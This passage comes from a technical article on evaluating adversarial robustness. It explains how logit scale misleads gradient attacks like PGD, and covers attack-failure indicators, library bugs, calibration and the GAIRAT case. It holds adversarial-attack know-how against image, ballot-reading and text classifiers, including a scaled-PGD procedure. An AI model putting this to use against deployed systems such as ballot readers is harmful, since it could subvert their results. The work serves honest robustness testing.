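Float32 handles this easily. The label is still "mark", with 99.994% confidence, but the gradient now has two usable terms. There is only one wrong class, so its share of the gradient is always 1, and reducing the scale cannot make the direction more diffuse.

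Counting zero gradients can miss distorted ones. A second swatch had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, a gap of about 36.6. Its gradient was not zero, but a gap that large is in the distorted range, where the true-class term is missing. The damage may be small here because the two logits are nearly equal and opposite, so a change that raises one probably lowers the other.

The researchers then attacked all six models with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using either cross-entropy or the margin loss. They describe the margin loss as a modified DLR loss, but for two classes they kept only the DLR numerator, which is the margin. The table gives ResNet-20's robust accuracy.

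| Training images | Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bubbles | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain bubbles | margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Bubbles and swatches | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Bubbles and swatches | margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

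For the model trained on plain bubbles, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 100% even at 255/255, where the attacker could have submitted any image, while the margin-loss attack reduced it to 0%. The two attacks agree at 4/255 and 8/255, so the cross-entropy result may well be correct at those limits. But the evidence of robustness there comes from the margin-loss attack, which was able to change the image and still failed. The cross-entropy result isn't evidence, because an attack that cannot change the image would leave accuracy at 100% for any model.

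The model trained with swatches shows why a tester should look beyond the first step. Only 179 of its 1,000 sampled bubbles (17.9%) had a zero gradient at that step, and ordinary PGD left a similar accuracy, about 16.6%, at every ε. But under APGD with cross-entropy, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as ε grew. Perhaps APGD's larger early steps carried more images into regions where the gradient was zero.

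Another of the six models, a vision transformer called Twins, kept 24.3% accuracy under cross-entropy at 4/255 when trained with swatches, but only 1.1% under the margin loss. Accuracy under both losses fell to 0% at 8/255 and stayed there, so the error was visible only by comparing the losses, not from the accuracy curve.

The study's comparison of single-step and iterative attacks is harder to interpret. Iterative attacks should do at least as well as single-step ones, and Athalye and colleagues list the reverse as a sign of masking. On the ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles, FGSM with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 0% at 255/255, while three iterative attacks left it at 100%. But if the first gradient is exactly zero, FGSM cannot change the image any more than the iterative attacks can. The FGSM runs presumably started from a different point or computed the gradient differently, so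 their success is weaker evidence of masking than the gap between the two losses.

Small errors in measured robustness matter when classifiers read ballots. Mahmood and colleagues describe a race with a two-point margin that 12% of voters leave blank. An attacker who alters every ballot could reverse the result with a success rate of 10%, if 30% of the voters whose ballots then showed two choices resubmitted them unchanged. However, printing made the attack less reliable. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the ResNet-20 trained with swatches misread every altered blank bubble in digital form but read 96.2% correctly after printing, scanning and noise removal. A simpler linear classifier still misread all of them.

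### Whether the ballot study was the first

Two papers from 2020 reported this kind of masking in classifiers without a defence before Mahmood and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to observe it. Gupta and Ajanthan found vanishing gradients in their binary networks, which had not been adversarially trained, and corrected them by rescaling the logits. Lee and Chandrakasan found the problem in conventionally trained networks on three image datasets. On one of these networks, at a perturbation size of 4/255, accounting for near-zero loss reduced accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. On another, it reduced accuracy under FGSM from 19.78% to 3.36%.

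The claim to be first is therefore wrong, but the ballot study found a far more extreme case. Without the correction, PGD still usually broke the conventional networks in the 2020 work, but it failed completely on the plain-bubble ResNet-20.

The earlier work also suggests that this happens because training can keep lowering the cross-entropy of correctly classified images by enlarging the logits, unless the training procedure penalises large weights. Lee and Chandrakasan found that their correction lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.71 points on a network trained without such a penalty and by 4.48 points on one trained with it. The ballot ResNet-20 was trained without a weight penalty on an easy task, and reached 99.96% training accuracy. Any undefended model trained this way should get the same checks as a proposed defence.

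### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six automatic tests, each with a suggested remedy.

| Indicator | Condition that triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the whole gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | replace the faulty part of the calculation |
| Unstable predictions | the loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 nearby points | average the loss over random changes |
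| Silent success | an earlier image fooled the model, but the final one does not | return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | the last 10 steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in loss | take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | the image fools a stand-in model but not the target | attack the complete target |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails with no limit on ε | change the loss |

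The tester runs the first two checks on a small sample, ten images in the paper's experiments, before starting the full attack. The next three checks use the results of that attack. If these reveal no problem and the attack still fails, the tester runs the unconstrained attack on another small sample.

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. Robust accuracy was between 32% and 95% in the original evaluations and between 0% and 9% under the corrected attacks. As a control, they tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one with PGD, and neither test triggered any indicators.

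Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had broken years earlier, shows how the indicators respond to overconfidence. The original attack left accuracy at 95% and triggered two indicators, unavailable gradients and unconstrained attack failure. It did not trigger the indicator for incomplete optimization, because an attack that makes no progress shows no late improvement. APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 99%. Computing the loss from the logits without softmax reduced it to 1%.

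An underconfident model might trigger none of the six indicators. Its gradient is not zero, its loss can be smooth, and the attack can converge and can succeed when the perturbation size is unbounded. The procedure does not compare cross-entropy with the margin loss at the ε under test, so the tester should add that comparison. Pintor and colleagues stress that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is triggered.

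A triggered indicator also needs interpretation. Another six robust models all triggered the unconstrained-failure test under APGD, on two to five of ten images for five models and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues concluded that these evaluations were unreliable. The result proves that the attack can get stuck, but it doesn't estimate the error at 8/255. The ballot model trained on plain bubbles would fail the same test under cross-entropy, although its measured accuracy at 8/255 was the same under both losses.

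### Faults in the attack code

The silent-success indicator detects a fault in the attack's implementation, not the model. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used Python libraries returned the last image, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. If the last image does not fool the model, a tester who scores only that image wrongly counts the attack as a failure.

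*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) examined attack code on a much larger scale, running 102 implementations of 20 attacks with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. Its "optimality" score compares an attack's whole curve of accuracy against ε with the curve obtained by taking the best result any attack achieved on each image. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best result on every image.

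The same attack could score very differently depending on the library. Under an ℓ1 limit, which bounds the sum of all the changes to an image, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the original code but 26% in a library called ART. The ART version made five random starts by default instead of one and used up its budget before exploring smaller perturbations. Other faults were easier to notice, such as crashes on images with a particular label.

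On ImageNet, under an ℓ∞ limit, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. On CIFAR-10 the two performed about equally well. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. ImageNet's thousand classes could make the cross-entropy gradient especially diffuse, but the two versions also differed in code, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

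Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise testers to audit an implementation before relying on it. A simple audit for a logit scaling attack is to check that every image that fools the rescaled copy also fools the original, since both models should give every image the same label. If an image fools only the copy, and the top two logits are not nearly equal, the two models are not processing the image in the same way and the tester should look for a bug.

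## Choosing the scale and running the attack

When the checks suggest that the scale of the logits has misled an attack, the tester can change the scale and attack again. No formula gives the best α in advance, so the simplest method is to try several values, each ten times the last:

```
broken = { }
for α in 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100:
    copy = original model with its logits multiplied by α
    for each test image x, with true class y, that the original labels correctly:
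        run PGD from x on the cross-entropy of copy
        if the original mislabels any image x′ that PGD visits:
            add x to broken; save x′ and α
robust accuracy = (images labelled correctly − images in broken) / all test images
```

PGD takes its gradients from the copy, but an image counts as broken only if the original model misclassifies it. The tester should check every image PGD visits, not just the one with the highest cross-entropy, because a misclassified image can have a lower cross-entropy than a correctly classified one.

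ℓ∞ PGD can keep the same step size at every α. In an attack that steps in proportion to the raw gradient, α also changes the length of each step, so the tester would be varying two things at once.

### How wide the grid should be

The logit gaps give a rough range of α to try. Float32 starts to lose part of the gradient when the true class's scaled lead reaches 17, so α must be below 17 divided by the unscaled lead. For the ballot classifier, with a lead of 97.8, that means an α below about 0.17. To give the runner-up at least half of the weight in the gradient's direction, α must be above log(K − 2) divided by the runner-up's unscaled lead over the other wrong classes, which was about 7 in the ten-class example. A grid from 0.01 to 100 covers both cases.

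The grid of α values does not cover every model. One CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 lost most of its apparent robustness when testers divided its logits by a million, which is an α of 0.000001. If the lowest robust accuracy is at either end of the grid, the tester should extend the grid in that direction until accuracy stops falling.

The grid should include α = 1 because rescaling can also weaken an attack. Hitaj and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 on three adversarially trained networks. GAIRAT had its lowest accuracy at α = 10, but the other two networks had their lowest at α = 1. Attacking those two only at α = 10 would have overestimated their robustness.

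### One scale for all images or one for each

A tester can report the result of the single most damaging α, or count an image as broken if any α breaks it. The second count is never higher, and it can be much lower. Suppose a model labels five images, A to E, correctly, and the attack gives these results:

| Scale factor α | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B | 60% |
| 1 | B, C | 60% |
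| 10 | C, D | 60% |
| any of the three | A, B, C, D | 20% |

Four of the five images have adversarial examples within the limit, and the tester has found them for all four. A reader who looked only at the first three rows might wrongly conclude that scale makes no difference to this model.

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way for any set of attacks, taking the worst result for each image and then averaging over the images. They add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to this combined figure. Croce and Hein count the same way in AutoAttack, and in their results the gap between the combined figure and the strongest single attack varies. On one CIFAR-10 network, the four attacks left robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% separately and 29.35% together. On many other networks, the gap was no more than a few tenths of a point.

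Choosing α on the test images does not inflate the count of broken images, although fitting a model's settings to its test set usually inflates the result. Each broken image comes with an altered version that fools the original model, however the tester found it, so the robust accuracy remains a valid upper bound for the test images.

### Showing that the scale made the difference

Pooling the results of every attack gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy, but it does not show that rescaling lowered the bound. A sweep over five values of α runs PGD five times, and the extra random starts can find more adversarial examples even if α has no effect. Extra starts did find more on one of the binary networks in the previous section.

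For a fair comparison, the unscaled attack should get as much computation as the sweep. If the sweep uses one start of 100 steps at each of five scales, the tester should also run five starts of 100 steps at α = 1. If the sweep then breaks images that the unscaled attack does not, the scale is more likely to be the reason. Comparisons between individual values of α should use the same number of steps and starts for each value, and preferably the same starting points.

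The α = 1 result must also come from the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved weights. Published figures are a poor substitute because they may come from a different training run, random seed or attack code. The main table in Hitaj et al. lists their results at α = 10 beside figures reported in other papers. Their plots include α = 1, which is the better comparison.

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to report all the settings of an attack and how they chose them. For a scaled attack, these include the grid of α values, whether α multiplies or divides the logits, the numerical precision, and the number of steps and starts. The robust accuracy at each α is worth reporting next to the pooled figure, since a much lower accuracy at values other than α = 1 shows that the standard test was unreliable for this model.

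A full sweep takes a lot of compute. With five scales, 100 steps and 1,000 images, a single start per image requires 500,000 forward and backward passes. A tester with limited compute can sweep a few hundred images first and then run the most damaging scales on the rest. Skipping images that an earlier scale has already broken reduces the work further, but the tester can no longer measure accuracy separately at each later scale.

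### Calibrating the copy or searching for the worst case

A tester can also choose α by optimization instead of from a grid. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan et al., 2024) compares two ways of doing this on text classifiers, working with the temperature T = 1/α.

Their cheaper method calibrates the copy on unaltered examples. It uses temperature scaling, the method of Guo and colleagues, to find the α that makes the correct labels of a validation set most probable:

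minimize over α: the sum of CE(αz(x), y) over the validation examples (x, y)

The model has to process each example only once, because the saved logits can be reused for each value of α. Raina and colleagues used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps.

The other method searches directly for the α that gives the lowest robust accuracy. For each candidate α, it attacks the validation set and measures how many examples the model still classifies correctly. This accuracy changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. Raina and colleagues used the Brent–Dekker method, which repeatedly narrows an interval around the lowest value found. It assumes that accuracy falls to a single minimum and then rises as α increases, and their measurements roughly fit this assumption.

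The direct search measures what the tester wants to know, but it requires a full attack for every value it tries. If the model runs behind an online service, the search also sends many similar queries, which the operator may notice and block. Calibration sends only ordinary examples, so Raina and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for any robustness test.

### The results on film reviews

The main experiments used the language model DeBERTa, trained to label film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. The results are averages over three training runs. Without an attack, the model classified 88.96% of the test reviews correctly, with an average confidence of 97.08%.

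They attacked it with four standard methods, using a public library's default settings. PWWS and Textfooler replace words with near-synonyms, BAE uses another language model to propose replacements, and DeepWordBug changes individual characters.

They then made two copies of the model, changing only the temperature. The overconfident copy had an average confidence of 99.98%, and the underconfident one had 50.00007%, just above the two-class minimum of 50%. All three versions have the same adversarial examples, so any difference in measured accuracy is an error of the attack.

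A fourth model, DDi-AT, came from a form of adversarial training published in 2023. Nobody had set its temperature deliberately, but its average confidence was 99.97%. Raina and colleagues traced this to a step that rescales every training gradient to the same length. When they shortened only the gradients above a certain length instead, average confidence fell to 97.16%.

The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent. In each case, the testers ran the attack on the rescaled copy and then tried the altered reviews on the unmodified model.

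| Model | How the testers chose α | BAE | Textfooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | α = 1 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Overconfident | α = 1 | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
| Overconfident | calibration | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
| Overconfident | direct search | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.90 | 21.06 |
| Underconfident | α = 1 | 31.21 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |
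| Underconfident | calibration | 31.52 | 21.89 | 27.58 | 31.52 |
| Underconfident | direct search | 31.44 | 17.82 | 20.86 | 21.98 |
| DDi-AT | α = 1 | 39.18 | 56.54 | 61.07 | 66.73 |
| DDi-AT | calibration | 31.80 | 18.36 | 23.08 | 22.89 |
| DDi-AT | direct search | 31.80 | 18.88 | 22.16 | 22.28 |

Under PWWS, overconfidence alone nearly tripled the measured accuracy, from 20.42% to 59.29%, and calibration brought it back to 20.45%. The direct search did no better on this model, although it required much more computation. The search tuned α with DeepWordBug only, but the same α also worked for the other three attacks.

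DDi-AT's accuracy fell from 61.07% to 23.08%. Its real accuracy is unknown, because there is no other version of the same model to determine it from, but after calibration its gain over the baseline is less than three points. Results varied by about two points between training runs, so even that gain is uncertain.

Other settings of DDi-AT did better, and the uncalibrated test ranked them in the wrong order. DDi-AT runs its own short attack on every training batch. With three steps in that attack, accuracy under PWWS was 61.07% before calibration and 23.08% after. With five steps it was 55.53% and 31.08%, and with seven it was 40.06% and 31.21%. A developer relying on the uncalibrated test would have picked the three-step version, which was the least robust.

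In a control experiment on the baseline and four adversarially trained models with ordinary confidence, calibration changed accuracy under PWWS by at most 0.2 points, so it is unlikely to have lowered these figures simply by making every attack stronger.

Raina and colleagues also attacked DDi-AT with altered reviews that they had crafted on the baseline. Under PWWS, this left 50.00% accuracy and was much less effective than attacking a calibrated copy. Unlike a rescaled copy, which makes exactly the same mistakes as its target, the baseline is a different network with its own mistakes.

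More flexible forms of calibration lose this advantage. Multiclass Platt scaling adjusts each class separately, which can change which logit is largest, so an input that fools the copy may not fool the original. With Platt scaling, the overconfident model's accuracy under PWWS was 37.46%, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points between runs.

### Why calibration failed on the underconfident model

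Calibration should also have worked on the underconfident copy. The underconfident and overconfident copies each multiply the baseline's logits by a constant, so, apart from rounding, the rescaled model that makes the labels most likely is the same in all three cases. If the search had found that model, accuracy under PWWS would have been about 20.5% instead of 27.58%.

The temperature search was at fault. Raina and colleagues point out that an underconfident model needs a temperature between 0 and 1, a much narrower range than the temperatures above 1 that an overconfident model needs. The calibrated copy's average confidence was 50.00004%, slightly lower than before, so the search had not brought the temperature any closer to the right value.

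At a confidence of 50.00007%, the two logits differ by only about 0.000003 on average. Restoring ordinary confidence requires lowering the temperature T from about 1 to about one millionth. But at T = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to T is at most about 0.0000014, so 5,000 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 would change T by less than 0.0001.

The direct search compares accuracies at widely separated temperatures, so it does not depend on this slope and can leave the flat region. It reduced accuracy under PWWS to 20.86%.

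A tester can get the same benefit without running any attacks. The cross-entropy of αz is convex in α, so it has no false minimum where a search could get stuck. Computing it from saved logits over a wide logarithmic grid, then refining around the lowest value, would avoid the failure with very little computation. The tester should also confirm that the copy's average confidence is close to its accuracy. For the overconfident model, the copy's average confidence was 90.36% and its accuracy was 88.96%.

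### Why attacks without gradients also failed

PWWS and TextFooler change words one at a time and observe the effect on the output probabilities, without computing a gradient through the model. Both first rank the words of a review by their influence on the output, so that they can replace the most influential ones first.

Overconfidence disrupted this ranking. Raina and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the word rankings from the baseline and the overconfident copy, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. It averaged 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for Textfooler. They attribute the low correlation to the very narrow range in which the probabilities can vary, which gives the attack a noisy signal.

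Rounding is probably a large part of the reason. Suppose the correct label leads by 6 in the baseline's logits, and removing one of three words reduces the lead to 5.5, 4 or 2. The probability of the correct label falls from 0.9975 to 0.9959, 0.982 or 0.881, so the third word matters most. At α = 10 the leads are 60, 55, 40 and 20. In float32 all four probabilities round to exactly 1, so the three words look equally unimportant. Exact arithmetic would preserve the ranking of the words, because with two classes a smaller lead always means a lower probability.

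An underconfident model loses precision near 0.5 instead. Float32 can represent only about a dozen values between 0.5 and the average confidence of 0.5000007. An attack can still rank the words, but only coarsely. This fits the smaller error in the table, where PWWS left 25.17% accuracy instead of 20.42%.

With more than two classes, underconfidence also changes what the probability measures. For a very small α,

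p_y ≈ (1/K) · (1 + α(z_y − the average of all the logits))

An attack that lowers p_y then lowers the true logit relative to the average class rather than the runner-up, which is another form of the diffuse direction from the second section. On AGNews, a set of news articles on four topics, underconfidence raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 42.25% to 70.79%. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because on a set of tweets with six emotions, underconfidence raised accuracy only from 11.80% to 15.22%.

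To fix such an attack, the tester must rescale the logits before softmax rounds the result. If a service returns only the rounded probability 1, no choice of α can recover the top logit's lead over the others. An attack that uses only labels avoids the problem because α doesn't change them, but it needs far more queries.

### What one scale factor cannot correct

The Rotten Tomatoes task has only one wrong class, so α cannot make the gradient's direction more or less diffuse, and the experiments test only the rounding problem. Any α that avoids rounding should work about equally well here. The results agree with this, as the attacks did as well on the baseline at 97% confidence as on the calibrated copy at 90%.

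With many classes, a well-calibrated copy may not be the best one to attack. For example, a robust image classifier with about 60% accuracy and about 60% confidence is already well calibrated. Calibration would leave its α near 1, even if a larger α would concentrate the gradient on the runner-up class and make the attack succeed on more images. For such models, the tester needs the grid or the direct search. The grid is safer because α affects both precision and the gradient's direction when there are many classes, and accuracy may have more than one minimum as α varies.

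Different images can also need opposite corrections. An image whose true class leads by 60 needs an α below about 0.28 to avoid distortion. The ten-class example needed an α of about 7 for a reasonably sharp direction. No single α suits both, which is another reason to count an image as broken if any α breaks it. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is not optimal because it depends on one number.

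The best α for an image may suit only part of the attack. If the top logit starts with a lead of 60, an α small enough to restore the gradient at the start can make the gradient's direction very diffuse as PGD nears the decision boundary. Yu and colleagues therefore recompute the scale before every step.

A fixed α also requires the model's logit scale to stay fixed. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a new random number at every query, so no constant factor can cancel it. α also can't correct a gradient that is made incorrect deeper in the network, for example by a component that adds noise or rounds its input. If robust accuracy stays level across the whole grid, that is evidence that the output scale is not interfering with the attack, but something else still could be.

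## The GAIRAT case

GAIRAT is a 2020 adversarial training method that gives some training images far more weight than others. Its developers reported a large gain in robust accuracy under PGD. In 2021, Hitaj and colleagues eliminated that gain by multiplying the logits by 10. In later tests with AutoAttack, GAIRAT was about ten points less robust than the standard adversarial training it was meant to improve. The logits were too small, although both the 2021 report and a later paper described the problem in ways that suggest they were too large.

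### How GAIRAT weights its training images

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the problem of limited network capacity. A network that easily fits all its ordinary training images may still fail to fit the attacked versions, because it has to give the right label throughout a region around each image. Even the larger networks they trained on CIFAR-10 hardly reached zero error on attacked training images within 100 epochs.

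They also noticed that PGD fails on more and more of the training images as training goes on. These "guarded" images come to dominate the loss, and the few "attackable" ones near the decision boundary get little attention. Zhang and colleagues blamed this imbalance for robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Their remedy was to weight each image by how quickly PGD fools the current model on it:

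1. Run PGD on the image for K steps (10 in their experiments). Before each step, check the label, and add 1 to a counter κ if it is still correct.
2. Turn the counter into a weight: w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2
3. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, multiply each attacked image's cross-entropy by the result, and update the model on the total.

The counter is a proxy for the distance to the decision boundary. It is 0 for an image that the model misclassifies without any attack, and 10 for one that it still classifies correctly before the last step. Since tanh rises from −1 to 1, w lies between 0 and 1. A very large λ gives every image the same weight, as in standard adversarial training. The table shows a batch of four images with λ = 0, the value used in the paper's main experiments.

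| Counter κ | Weight w | Share of the batch's total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 8 | 0.0025 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.003% |

The last image gets about 1/22,000 of the first image's weight. Because the counter is not very informative while the model is still poor, the main experiments used equal weights for the first 60 of 120 epochs.

The counter comes from PGD on the cross-entropy, so it has the same weaknesses as that attack. If the model's gradients become misleading, PGD can fail to change the prediction on an image close to the boundary within its ten steps, and GAIRAT will then treat that image as guarded and give it almost no weight.

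### The gains its developers reported

Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-32-10, a wide 32-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and reported the median results as percentages. They tested with PGD-20 and with a stronger attack called PGD+, which takes 40 steps of size 0.01 from each of five random starts. Both attacks limited the perturbation to 0.031.

| Checkpoint | Training method | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
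|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | standard adversarial training | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| Best | GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| Last | standard adversarial training | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| Last | GAIRAT | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |

GAIRAT gained four to seven points of robust accuracy and lost about one point of ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that robustness and accuracy need not trade off.

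The paper also contains warning signs. Moving from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowered the accuracy of the last GAIRAT checkpoint by 3.4 points, but that of standard adversarial training by only 0.7. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same weighting to TRADES, the weighted version led plain TRADES by 6.9 points under PGD-20 but only 2.4 under PGD+ (at the best checkpoints). In an appendix, they report that Carlini and Wagner's attack, which targets the margin, reduced both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training to around 40% on a smaller network, ResNet-18, erasing GAIRAT's whole gain. They attributed this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and left it for future work. They checked whether PGD had converged by raising the number of steps from 10 to 100, but as an earlier section showed, this check can't detect a misleading gradient.

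They had also used PGD-20 to design the method. The tanh curve did better under PGD-20 than a similar curve half as steep. Smaller values of λ and a shorter initial period of equal weights, which both strengthen the reweighting, also raised PGD-20 accuracy. They picked the best checkpoint by PGD-20 accuracy too. If PGD-20 was failing to find adversarial examples for these models, each of these choices would have favoured the versions on which it failed most.

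### What the scaled attack found

The best published GAIRAT model was trained with extra data, so Hitaj and colleagues used the developers' public code to retrain GAIRAT on the CIFAR-10 training images alone. They attacked it with PGD-20 and PGD+ at the same limit of 0.031, varying α from 0.01 to 100. For comparison, they also attacked models trained with standard adversarial training and with friendly adversarial training (FAT), an earlier method that trains on images the attack has only just pushed over the decision boundary.

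| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD-20, as published | PGD+, as published | PGD-20, α = 10 | PGD+, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 | 52.61 | 49.96 |
| FAT | 88.18 | 46.79 | 45.80 | 68.63 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 | 43.89 | 43.27 |

Logit scaling lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by 9.9 points under PGD-20 and by 7.1 under PGD+, which left it below the published figures for the other two methods. The same scaling weakened the attack on those methods.

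The columns do not all describe the same networks. Hitaj and colleagues took the published figures from earlier work, and they match the GAIRAT paper's last-checkpoint results, which are medians of five training runs. The α = 10 figures for GAIRAT come from the retrained network, and those for standard adversarial training come from a public model by Mądry and colleagues. Different networks could therefore account for part of each gap between the columns. That part is probably small for standard adversarial training, since Mądry and colleagues had reported about 46% for their model at almost the same limit.

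The α sweep compares each network with itself, which removes this doubt about the direction of the effect. Under both attacks, GAIRAT had its lowest accuracy at α = 10, and the other two methods had theirs at α = 1. So scaling reduced GAIRAT's apparent robustness but made the attacks less effective against the other two. The size of GAIRAT's fall in accuracy is less certain than it appears in the table.

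In the FAT row, accuracy at α = 10 was slightly higher under PGD+ than under PGD-20, even though PGD+ tries 200 altered images for each original and counts the model as failing if any of them fools it. An attack that was making progress would normally benefit from ten times as many tries, so both attacks were probably close to useless on FAT at that scale.

### Vanished gradients or a diffuse direction

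Hitaj and colleagues argued that multiplying the logits by 10 restores a stronger gradient, which makes PGD work again. They cited Croce and Hein's 2020 experiment as support, but that experiment shrank the logits, as described earlier. A larger α does increase the size of an underconfident model's gradient, but ℓ∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so the increase in size alone doesn't change its steps.

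If GAIRAT's gradients had vanished in softmax, the true class's logit would have had to lead by 17 or more, and an α below 1 would have helped. The sweep included values down to 0.01, but none gave a lower result than α = 10. This is what we would expect if the gradient's direction were diffuse because GAIRAT's logits lie so close together that all the wrong classes contribute to the gradient. A larger α would then let the runner-up dominate.

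Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the logits a year later, in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022). They trained models with several defences that treat training images unequally, attacked the training images, and recorded how far the true class's logit exceeded the highest logit among the other classes. On WRN-34-10, a wide network, this margin averaged 6.96 for standard adversarial training and 0.72 for GAIRAT.

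A lead of 0.72 limits softmax confidence to 67% and is far below 17, where float32 starts to lose part of the gradient. That lead comes from attacked images. Leads are larger at the start of an attack, but they would have to be more than twenty times larger to reach 17.

The same two average leads also suggest why α = 10 helped against GAIRAT but not against standard adversarial training. For a typical image, rounding starts to distort the gradient when α reaches 17 divided by the average lead, which is about 2.4 for standard adversarial training and about 24 for GAIRAT. At α = 10, the scaled lead is about 70 for standard adversarial training, well inside the distorted range, but only about 7 for GAIRAT. At α = 100, GAIRAT's scaled lead would reach 72, which may be why its accuracy in the 2021 sweep was lowest at α = 10 rather than at 100.

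In the α sweep by Kanai and colleagues, the accuracy of GAIRAT and of MAIL, another reweighting defence, tended to fall as α rose, which again suggests that their logits are too small. Kanai and colleagues also compared PGD on the two losses. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Leads are averages over attacked training images at the end of training, and accuracies are percentages on test images.

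| Training method | Average lead | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| MART | 3.46 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 46.9 |
| MMA | −0.56 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 37.2 |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 37.7 |

(MART puts extra emphasis on images that the model gets wrong, and MMA adapts the size of the perturbation to each image.)

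GAIRAT appears to be the most robust model when attacked with the cross-entropy loss, seven points ahead of the next model, but it is the least robust when attacked with the margin loss. This would be expected if the cross-entropy gradient had a diffuse direction, because that gradient turns towards the margin gradient as α grows. On the wider network, the margin loss reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 44.4%, close to the 43.89% that Hitaj and colleagues had found at α = 10 on a slightly different network.

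Two further findings support this. Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that GAIRAT's output probabilities have high entropy, meaning that softmax spreads the probability over many classes. Kanai and colleagues found that GAIRAT had the smallest cross-entropy gradients of all the models they compared, although its steepest logits had larger gradients than those of standard adversarial training. The factor 1 − p_y cannot explain such small gradients when confidence is this low. More likely, the contributions of the different wrong classes to the gradient largely cancel out.

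Kanai and colleagues attributed GAIRAT's resistance to PGD to its small gradients. Size alone cannot be the reason, since PGD's sign step discards it, but cancellation also changes the signs. Zhang and colleagues had interpreted small loss gradients more favourably, as indicating a flatter decision boundary. That inference is unsafe because multiplying the logits by a small α also shrinks the gradient without moving the boundary.

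The diffuse-direction account still has gaps. It depends on how far the runner-up leads the other wrong classes, but the table shows only how far the true class leads the runner-up. MMA has an even smaller average lead than GAIRAT, yet the two losses gave almost the same accuracy on it. On other datasets too, the average lead evidently does not predict how far PGD will overestimate a model's accuracy. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, GAIRAT's average lead was large, at 3.91, but switching to the margin loss cut its accuracy from 60.4% to 40.6%. On CIFAR-100, the lead was only 0.68 and there are a hundred classes, so the direction ought to be very diffuse, but accuracy fell only from 26.0% to 21.9%.

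A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by repeating the α = 1 attack in float64. Accuracy should fall sharply if rounding in softmax is the cause, but hardly change if the direction is diffuse.

### Why reweighting made the model weaker

Logit scaling can make attacks fail, which explains why GAIRAT looked more robust than standard adversarial training. But rescaling cannot create or remove an adversarial example, so it doesn't explain why GAIRAT is actually less robust. Kanai and colleagues traced the lower robustness to how GAIRAT's weighting of training examples affects the logit margins.

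Standard adversarial training split the training images into two groups, an easy one with large leads and a difficult one with leads near zero. GAIRAT and the other reweighting defences produced a single group with leads near zero. The extra weight did not raise the leads of the difficult images, and the easy images lost most of theirs.

They analysed a simplified case in which training moves the logits of one image directly. After long training on a cross-entropy with weight w, the true class's lead is roughly

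log(K · w · t)

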